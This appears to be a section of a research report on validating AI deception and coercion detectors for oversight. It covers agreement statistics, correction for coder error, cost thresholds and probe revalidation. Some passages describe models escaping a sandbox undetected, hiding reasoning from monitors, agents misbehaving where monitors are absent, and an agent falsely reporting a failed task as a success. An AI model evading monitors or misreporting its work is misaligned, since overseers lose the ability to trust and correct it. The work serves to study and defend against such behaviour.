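The detector can be slightly worse than a human coder and still pass, because it is cheaper. The size of this allowance, ε, is a judgement about costs. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.1 for crowd workers. A statistical test then checks whether the detector's true deficit is smaller than ε. The detector in the example passes easily with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.1, because 100 transcripts are too few to rule out a true deficit of 10 points when the observed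 deficit is 4.

The researcher repeats this for each coder and adjusts for running several tests. The detector passes overall if it beats at least half of the coders. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with six language models, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed, though many individual models failed.

The basic form of the test is unsuitable for rare behaviour. Suppose each coder marks 2% of transcripts as coercive, and a detector flags nothing. The detector differs from coder A only on the 2% that A marked, so A can lead by at most 2 points. That is well within any of the suggested allowances, and the same is true for every other coder, so the detector passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their datasets, where people gave the top score to 89% of items and a model that always gave the top score would have passed.

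They solve this by weighting each transcript by how rare its majority label is, so that the coercive transcripts together count as much as the innocent ones. This removes the useless detector's advantage, but the study needs many more transcripts. With two coercive transcripts in 100, the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted ones. With 20 in 1,000, it is equivalent to about 78, which is within the recommended range.

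*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that uses alpha. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if, at 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. Different people can label different items, so the test suits studies where many coders each read a few transcripts.

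This version is better at rejecting the useless detector. If three coders each mark 2% of the transcripts and have an alpha of 0.49, replacing one of them with a detector that flags nothing lowers alpha to 0.24. The detector fails because this drop of 0.25 exceeds the allowed 0.05.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Results depended mostly on the task. None of the 11 models tested on the Persuasion dataset passed. Three people had an alpha of 0.31 on that dataset, and replacing a person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. This is a reason for caution about using model judges as the reference for concepts such as persuasion or manipulation. Neither paper tests a probe.

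Both tests compare the detector with the people who took part, so they are easier to pass when the coders are careless. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if the coders have an alpha of at least 0.2, because a model that guesses at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. The crowd workers who coded persuasion between AI agents, with a kappa of 0.17, would not qualify. A detector can also pass overall but fail within some groups of people. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

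### Human agreement is a benchmark, not a ceiling

A detector can agree with coders more than the coders agree with each other. This happened with a language model when crowd workers coded conversations between AI agents, probably because the workers made different mistakes from one another.

The two coders with a kappa of 0.49 might each have found all ten coercive transcripts in 1,000 and wrongly marked a different ten. A perfect detector would mark only the ten real cases, so it would agree with each coder on 990 transcripts, for a kappa of 0.66.

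Omar and colleagues found this pattern in 49 of the 71 passing combinations, where replacing a person with the model raised agreement. One of their image datasets also has trusted labels, so they could check whether the models that passed were more accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

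However, higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy. Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect errors that the model and the coders share.

Agreement between human coders is still a useful benchmark. If two coders have a kappa of 0.49 with each other and the detector has a kappa of 0.20 with each of them, the detector is clearly labeling differently than they do. If its kappa with each coder is 0.50, it agrees with them about as well as another person would.

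### When the coders are wrong

When the behaviour is rare, coder error can make even a perfect detector look bad. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the coders have the 1% false-positive rate from the earlier example and also miss 10% of the deceptive transcripts. They would mark 90 deceptive transcripts and 999 non-deceptive ones. Scored against these 1,089 marks, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 8.3% and a precision of 90%. If 10% of the transcripts were deceptive and the coders' error rates stayed the same, its apparent recall would be 91%.

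Having several coders helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. With a majority vote among three such coders, about 97 deceptive transcripts and 30 innocent ones receive the label, and the perfect detector's apparent recall rises to 77%. If the researcher instead uses two coders and requires both to apply the label, 81 deceptive transcripts and about ten innocent ones receive it. Apparent recall then rises to 89%, but apparent precision falls to 81%. Real coders will share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

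In *In Validations We Trust?*, Song, Tolochko and colleagues (2020) used large-scale simulations of automated text analysis to compare the conclusions researchers would reach about an automated method using imperfect human labels with those they would reach using the true labels. Wrong conclusions were substantially more likely when nobody had ensured the quality of the human labels. They note that researchers often skip this check.

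If the researcher knows how often coders make mistakes, a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator can correct the totals:

true share = (share marked − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the coders' recall and f is their false-positive rate. In the example, the coders marked 1.089% of all transcripts, so the estimated share is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which matches the true share.

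The correction is very sensitive to f, though. If f is really 1% but the researcher believes it is 0.9%, the estimated share more than doubles, to 0.21%. If the researcher believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 transcripts already known to be innocent.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that used a model to search police crash reports for pregnant victims, avoids this by applying the correction only to reports that passed an initial screen. About 78% of those were real cases, compared with roughly one in a thousand overall. The same approach works for the detector with 90% recall. The coders would mark 91 of its 1,089 flagged transcripts, and the corrected number of real cases is between 89 and 91 whether the researcher sets f to 0.9%, 1% or 1.1%.

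Recall also depends on the unflagged transcripts, where the correction fails. If the coders read all 98,911 of them, they would mark 998, nearly all by mistake. The corrected number of missed cases is 121, 10 or −101, depending on which of the three values the researcher uses for f.

Removing the coders' mistakes is better than correcting for them afterwards. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, the coders would wrongly mark about ten. An expert can check all of those against tool logs or other records in an afternoon, still without seeing the detector's scores. If nobody does, each false mark will count as 99 missed cases.

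Error rates can also differ between easy and difficult material. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate them from a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, because a convenient set of clear cases would overstate the labellers' accuracy. They check Pinterest's labeller, a language model, against the majority vote of three people, and apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

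A low count from a labeller with poor recall is not evidence that a behaviour is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false-positive rate. In one case the judge reported no defects at all, and no correction can estimate the true rate from a count of zero.

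### Correcting later analyses

Researchers may also use a detector's labels to answer another question, such as whether deception is more common in long tasks. If the detector raises false alarms more often on longer transcripts, deception would appear more common in long tasks even if length makes no difference.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives a real example using Perspective, a tool that detects toxic comments. Its accuracy on a set of news comments was 92%, but it too often labeled comments as toxic when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. In an analysis using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but this relationship was undetectable with human labels.

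They used simulations to compare four ways of correcting such errors. Each combines automatic labels for a large dataset with information from a smaller set labelled by people. The simulated classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate. An error is systematic if it is related to something else in the analysis, as Perspective's errors were.

| Method | How it works | Result in the simulations | Main assumption |
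|---|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Predicts the human label from the automatic one and other variables | Worked for random errors in an explanatory variable | Errors are unrelated to the outcome |
| Multiple imputation | Fills in the missing human labels many times and pools the results | Worked for explanatory variables, even with systematic errors, but imprecisely; failed for outcomes | The data follow a joint normal distribution, which yes-or-no labels never do |
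| Pseudo-likelihood | Uses only summary error rates | Left some bias in every case | Error rates are known exactly and are the same for all material |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Models the classifier's errors and the main relationship together | Worked in all four cases | The model of the errors is correct |

TeBlunthuis and colleagues developed the last of these methods and recommend it as the default. It is also the only one of the four that their results support for the question about long tasks, because there the detector's label is the outcome and its errors depend on length. The researcher would have to include length in the model of the errors. The corrected answer can still be wrong if that model omits another influence on the errors.

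They also advise analysing the human labels alone before using a classifier. This gave unbiased but less precise answers in every simulation, and it may be enough to settle the question. Only one of the 48 published studies they reviewed had corrected for classification errors.

All four methods treat the human labels as correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues consider this reasonable when agreement between coders is very high. Otherwise, the researcher would need a more complicated model that estimates the coders' errors and the classifier's together, without observing the true labels.

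## How much agreement is enough to use a detector for oversight?

How much agreement a detector needs depends on its use. The detector in the earlier example raised 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 transcripts. It could be useful for choosing which transcripts people read, but not for suspending accounts automatically.

A detector could count as good enough for oversight if it meets the cut-offs that content analysts use, if it agrees with trained coders as well as they agree with each other, or if its catches do more good than its errors do harm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's argument about labels leads to a fourth answer, that no score against today's labels is enough for strategic deception.

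### Why demand for internal monitors is growing

Developers usually have one advanced model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This works less well if a model can plan without writing the plan down. In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in new models before their release. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

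The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

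In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

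OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, and it names activations as something else to monitor. Concept detectors are an obvious candidate for that job, but the need for them isn't evidence that they work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

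### Fixed cut-offs from content analysis

The simplest answer is to require an alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are reasonable for human coders' labels, which they were meant for. If two coders reach only 0.5 on a random sample, a researcher should hesitate to score anything against their labels.

The same cut-offs can mislead in both directions when applied to the example detector. On a balanced test set, the detector has a kappa of 0.89 and passes easily, but most of its alarms would be false in use. Its kappa is only 0.15 at a prevalence of 0.1%, so it fails there, even though a team could use it to find most of the deception with little effort.

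Kappa and alpha also stay the same if the detector and the coder are swapped, so they can't show which of the two marks more transcripts. If a coder marks 100 of 1,000 transcripts and a detector flags the same 100 and 50 others, kappa is 0.77, recall is 100% and precision is 67%. If the coder instead marks 150 and a second detector flags 100 of those and no others, kappa is still 0.77, but recall is 67% and precision is 100%. A company that suspends accounts automatically should much prefer the second detector, while one that needs to catch every case should prefer the first.

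Krippendorff advises setting a higher minimum when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. The sample-size guide from ATLAS.ti accordingly covers a minimum of 0.900 as well as the two familiar ones. For a category with 2% of the labels, the formula given earlier requires 1,363 transcripts for a minimum of 0.800 and about 2,750 for 0.900. Krippendorff's advice implies that no single minimum suits every use, but it doesn't specify how much higher the minimum should be when a mistake is ten times as harmful, or distinguish harmful false alarms from harmful misses.

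### Parity with trained coders

Krippendorff requires coders to have common enough qualifications to be "freely replaceable", so that it doesn't matter which of them labels a transcript. One could extend this to machines and accept any detector that can replace a coder without lowering agreement, which the alternative annotator test checks. The practical argument for this is that companies already rely on human reviewers, and a detector that makes the same mistakes at the same rate for less money seems no worse.

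This argument weakens as the number of transcripts grows. A coder who wrongly marks 1% of innocent transcripts makes about three mistakes in a batch of 300, while a detector with the same error rate makes about 10,000 in a million.

A detector's mistakes may also affect different people than reviewers' mistakes do. Reviewers' random errors are spread thinly across all users, while a detector that responds to talk of threats might flag every message from a crime writer and still have the same overall false-positive rate as the reviewers.

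A detector's label also can't be explained the way a coder's can. Krippendorff wants readers to be able to work backwards from a label, through the written instructions, to what it means, and nobody can do this with a probe's weights. If a user appeals against a suspension, a reviewer who relied on a coder's label can point to the line in the codebook that the message broke, but one who relied on a probe has only a score.

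Parity with human coders is also a weak standard if the coders perform poorly. The auditors who looked for sabotage did little better than chance, so matching them would be little reason to use a detector as a monitor.

Parity with human coders is a sensible standard when a detector takes over work that trained people already do well, on the same material and for the same purpose, such as coding the remaining transcripts in a study. But oversight usually involves far more transcripts and more serious consequences.

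### Error rates from the costs of mistakes

A company can instead work out the precision it needs from what its mistakes cost. Let p be the detector's precision, R the cost of reviewing one alarm, and V the value of catching one real case. Each review costs R and returns pV on average, so reviewing alarms pays when

pV > R, or p > R/V

If reviewing an alarm costs $10 and catching a case of deception is worth $1,000, a detector needs a precision of at least 1% for the reviews to be worth their cost. The example detector's precision is 8.3%. Reviewing its 1,089 alarms costs $10,890 and catches 90 cases, worth $90,000. If deception were ten times rarer, the same detector would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine would be real. Reviewing them would cost about $10,090, more than the $9,000 those catches would be worth.

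The rule applies to each additional alarm as well as to the average. Suppose the company lowers the threshold and gets 1,000 more alarms, of which five are real. Overall precision is still 4.5%, well above the minimum, but the extra reviews cost $10,000 and return only $5,000. The company should stop lowering the threshold when the next group of alarms would cost more to review than it would return.

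This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real case. If they recognise only a share q, the minimum rises to R/(qV). The auditors in the sabotage study caught 51% of sabotaged transcripts at one threshold, which would raise the minimum to about 2%. They also wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. Reviewers with those error rates would confirm 46 of the 90 real cases and about 310 of the 999 false alarms, so only 13% of the cases they confirmed would be real. Explicit threats should be much easier to judge than expert sabotage, but a company can't assume that human review will remove a detector's false alarms without testing its reviewers too.

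Automatic blocking requires a different calculation because no person checks the alarm. Let C be the cost of a wrongful block and M the cost of a miss. Blocking a flagged transcript costs (1 − p)C on average, and letting it through costs pM. Blocking is better when

(1 − p)C < pM, or p > C/(C + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, then C = 1, M = 4 and the minimum precision is 1/5, or 20%. The example detector falls short of this. Blocking every transcript it flags would do 999 units of harm by blocking innocent transcripts, while letting them all through would do 360 units by missing deceptive ones. To reach 20% precision with the same recall and prevalence, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.36%. A researcher would need about 830 independent innocent transcripts to show that the rate is that low.

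The company doesn't need an exact value for M. Blocking the transcripts this detector flags is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful block (999/90). Of the 98,911 transcripts it doesn't flag, 10 are deceptive. If a miss is more than about 9,890 times as bad as a wrongful block (98,901/10), the company should block all the unflagged transcripts too, which means not running the model in that setting at all. The detector helps with the decision only if the ratio is between these two values.

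A wrongly suspended user bears most of C, and a victim of the deception may bear most of M, so a company that counts only its own losses can misjudge both. Few studies measure C or M, and Gao's alarm-policy study measured neither.

Of the first three answers, the cost rule works best for a detector that raises alarms. Its inputs can be wrong, but people can debate them in a way they can't debate a bare cut-off. The rule also requires measuring precision on real traffic, which depends on correct labels.

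### When the right labels don't exist

If Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are right that researchers can't yet label strategic deception with confidence, nobody knows the precision or recall of a detector for it.

Despite this objection, the company can still use the detector for a review queue if it gives up the claim about strategy. A reviewer may not be able to tell why an agent reported a failed task as a success, but can compare the report with the log. If finding such a report is worth $1,000 to the company whatever the agent intended, the company can measure the detector's precision for reports that contradict the log and apply the cost rule to that precision. It can also use this narrower label for automatic blocking, as long as it doesn't tell the blocked user that it has detected an intent to deceive.

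This remedy doesn't work for a claim that a model is not strategically deceiving anyone, because that claim is about the very cases that have no labels.

Cooney and colleagues built model organisms with verified beliefs, which provide a partial answer to Smith and colleagues. A detector that misses lies in those models has a known weakness that its developers can try to fix. But the models cover only lies that researchers already know how to expose, so for now these tests are better for ruling out a detector than for showing that it is good enough to use.

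The objection is much weaker for concepts that coders can judge from the text, such as coercion, so a shortage of labels for strategic deception is no reason to reject a coercion detector.

### Why evidence of safety depends on recall

A developer may want to use a lack of alarms as evidence that a model is safe. False alarms are then a nuisance, since reviewers can read and dismiss them. The danger is deceptive transcripts that raise no alarm, which precision does not measure.

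Suppose a team runs a detector on 10,000 transcripts from a new model, reviews every alarm, and finds no deception. If r is the detector's recall and n the number of transcripts, the highest rate of deception consistent with this result at 95% confidence is about

3/(rn)

With a recall of 90%, up to 3.3 transcripts in 10,000 could be deceptive. If the team can show only that recall is at least 23%, as in the earlier example of reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts, the limit rises to 13. With a recall of 2%, the share of false denials that FAR.AI's probe caught on its model's free tier, the limit is 150. If recall is unknown, the result sets no limit, because a detector that never raises an alarm would give the same clean result for every model.

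Recall should be measured on the behaviour the model might actually show. In an AISI study described in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks, depending on how researchers had prepared them.

Recall on monitored transcripts also doesn't count deception in transcripts that no monitor reads. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that independent evaluators working inside an AI company could test, including that monitors cover every internal deployment and that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. A developer needs both claims to be true. If monitors cover 80% of transcripts and catch 90% of the deception in them, they catch 72% of all deception, provided that it is equally common in the unmonitored transcripts. An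 agent that knows where the monitors are would have reason to misbehave elsewhere, which would lower that figure.

### What each use requires

No AI laboratory, government institute or standards body appears to have published a minimum agreement, precision or recall that a concept detector must reach before it is used for oversight. General AI standards from bodies such as NIST, ISO or the European Union may contain a relevant figure, but published work on monitoring does not seem to use one. Gao set a minimum recall of 80% for the alarm-policy study, stressed that this figure was not a universal optimum, and found that none of the four tests supported a valid alarm policy.

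Industry has so far focused on how to measure monitoring. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI has committed to reporting its own results as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

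*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of negative cases they correctly leave unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.25. The example detector would score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89 at any prevalence, even when few of its alarms were correct. The measure is useful for comparing monitors, but a pass mark based on it wouldn't show whether it was practical to act on the alarms.

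The requirements in this table are a derivation from the arguments above and in earlier sections, not a published standard.

| Use | Reliability of human labels | Validity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory search | None in advance, but a careful reader checks each find | The detector's name can be a guess | Enough real finds to repay the reading |
| Queue for human review | Reviewers agree when they label flagged transcripts separately | The detector finds cases that a cheaper text search misses | Precision in real traffic above R/V, adjusted for cases reviewers miss |
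| Published rate estimate | Alpha of at least 0.800 on a random sample, or measured coder error rates | The codebook's definition matches the published name, and errors don't distort the comparisons | Recall and false-positive rate from a probability sample, with intervals and a correction |
| Automatic blocking | As for a rate estimate, with experts or records to settle disputes | Few false alarms on quoted, fictional and negated cases, and in each group of users | Precision above C/(C + M), and a certified false-positive rate per conversation |
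| Evidence that a model is safe | Labels from records or verified beliefs where readers can't see the behaviour | Tests cover every kind of behaviour that the safety claim rules out | A lower confidence limit on recall, and the share of transcripts monitored |

The uses in these rows need different balances of precision and recall, so they aren't ordered from easy to hard. A detector with 99% precision and 40% recall could be excellent for automatic blocking but nearly useless as evidence of safety. One with 99% recall and 5% precision would be the reverse.

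A published rate should be reported with both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, because false alarms raise the count and misses lower it. AISI used a monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand, and presented the counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some attempts. This is good practice, but a count is a lower bound only if false alarms don't outnumber misses. With 100 real cases, the example detector's 1,089 alarms would give a count almost eleven times the true number.

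### Revalidation after a model update

Test results for a detector apply only to the version of the model it was tested on. The model updates Shire and Kim studied often changed the false-alarm rate but left AUROC almost unchanged. A team can correct the change in false alarms by resetting the detector's threshold, but other updates damage the detector more.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and kept them fixed while changing the models in 12 ways. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trained the models further by adjusting a small set of added weights.

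Across 2,520 comparisons, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases after quantization and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Duan counts a probe as unusable if its AUROC is below 0.70. About one probe in seven fell below that threshold after fine-tuning, and none did after quantization.

The damage also depended on the concept. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusals. Even when AUROC fell only slightly, the practical loss could be larger. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. A company running a review queue could probably tolerate that loss, since it barely changes precision, but one that cites the detector's recall as evidence of safety would have to revise its claim.

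Most of the information that the original probes no longer picked up was still in the activations. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The original probes can also be repaired without labels. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the original probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan's criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, but the best results for harmful requests and personal information were close to the original scores.

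In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) designed probes that depend less on one model's activations. They run a fixed set of several hundred texts, called anchors, through each model. They describe any new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, and train the probe on these angles. Because every model processes the same anchors, the probe can move to another model without new labels. When they chose the source probe by first testing it on other models, AUROC on one set of potentially harmful chats fell from 0.875 on the original model to 0.836 on a different one. On another set, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864. These probes also held up better than ordinary ones after model updates. But transfer sometimes failed even when the new model's activations contained the relevant information, so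 a team still has to test the probe on each new model.

Deception will probably be harder to revalidate than the concepts in Duan's study. Its main tests used labels that describe the prompt, and a request for someone's address still involves personal information whichever model receives it. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model wrote and, under some definitions, on what it believed. An update can change both, so we can't learn from old labelled transcripts how the new version deceives. In a small check Duan also ran, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes on the model's response, compared with 0.03 for probes on the prompt.

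Duan recommends revalidating after any fine-tuning by default and spot-checking after quantization. A team can start with the easier steps, resetting the threshold on innocent transcripts and rerunning the labelled prompts. For a concept that concerns the model's own conduct, it then has to collect new transcripts from the updated model and have people code them with the frozen codebook. Duan also trained a predictor of which probes an update is likely to damage, but recommends using it only to decide what to check first. The updated model may have learned to misbehave in a way that none of the old tests cover.
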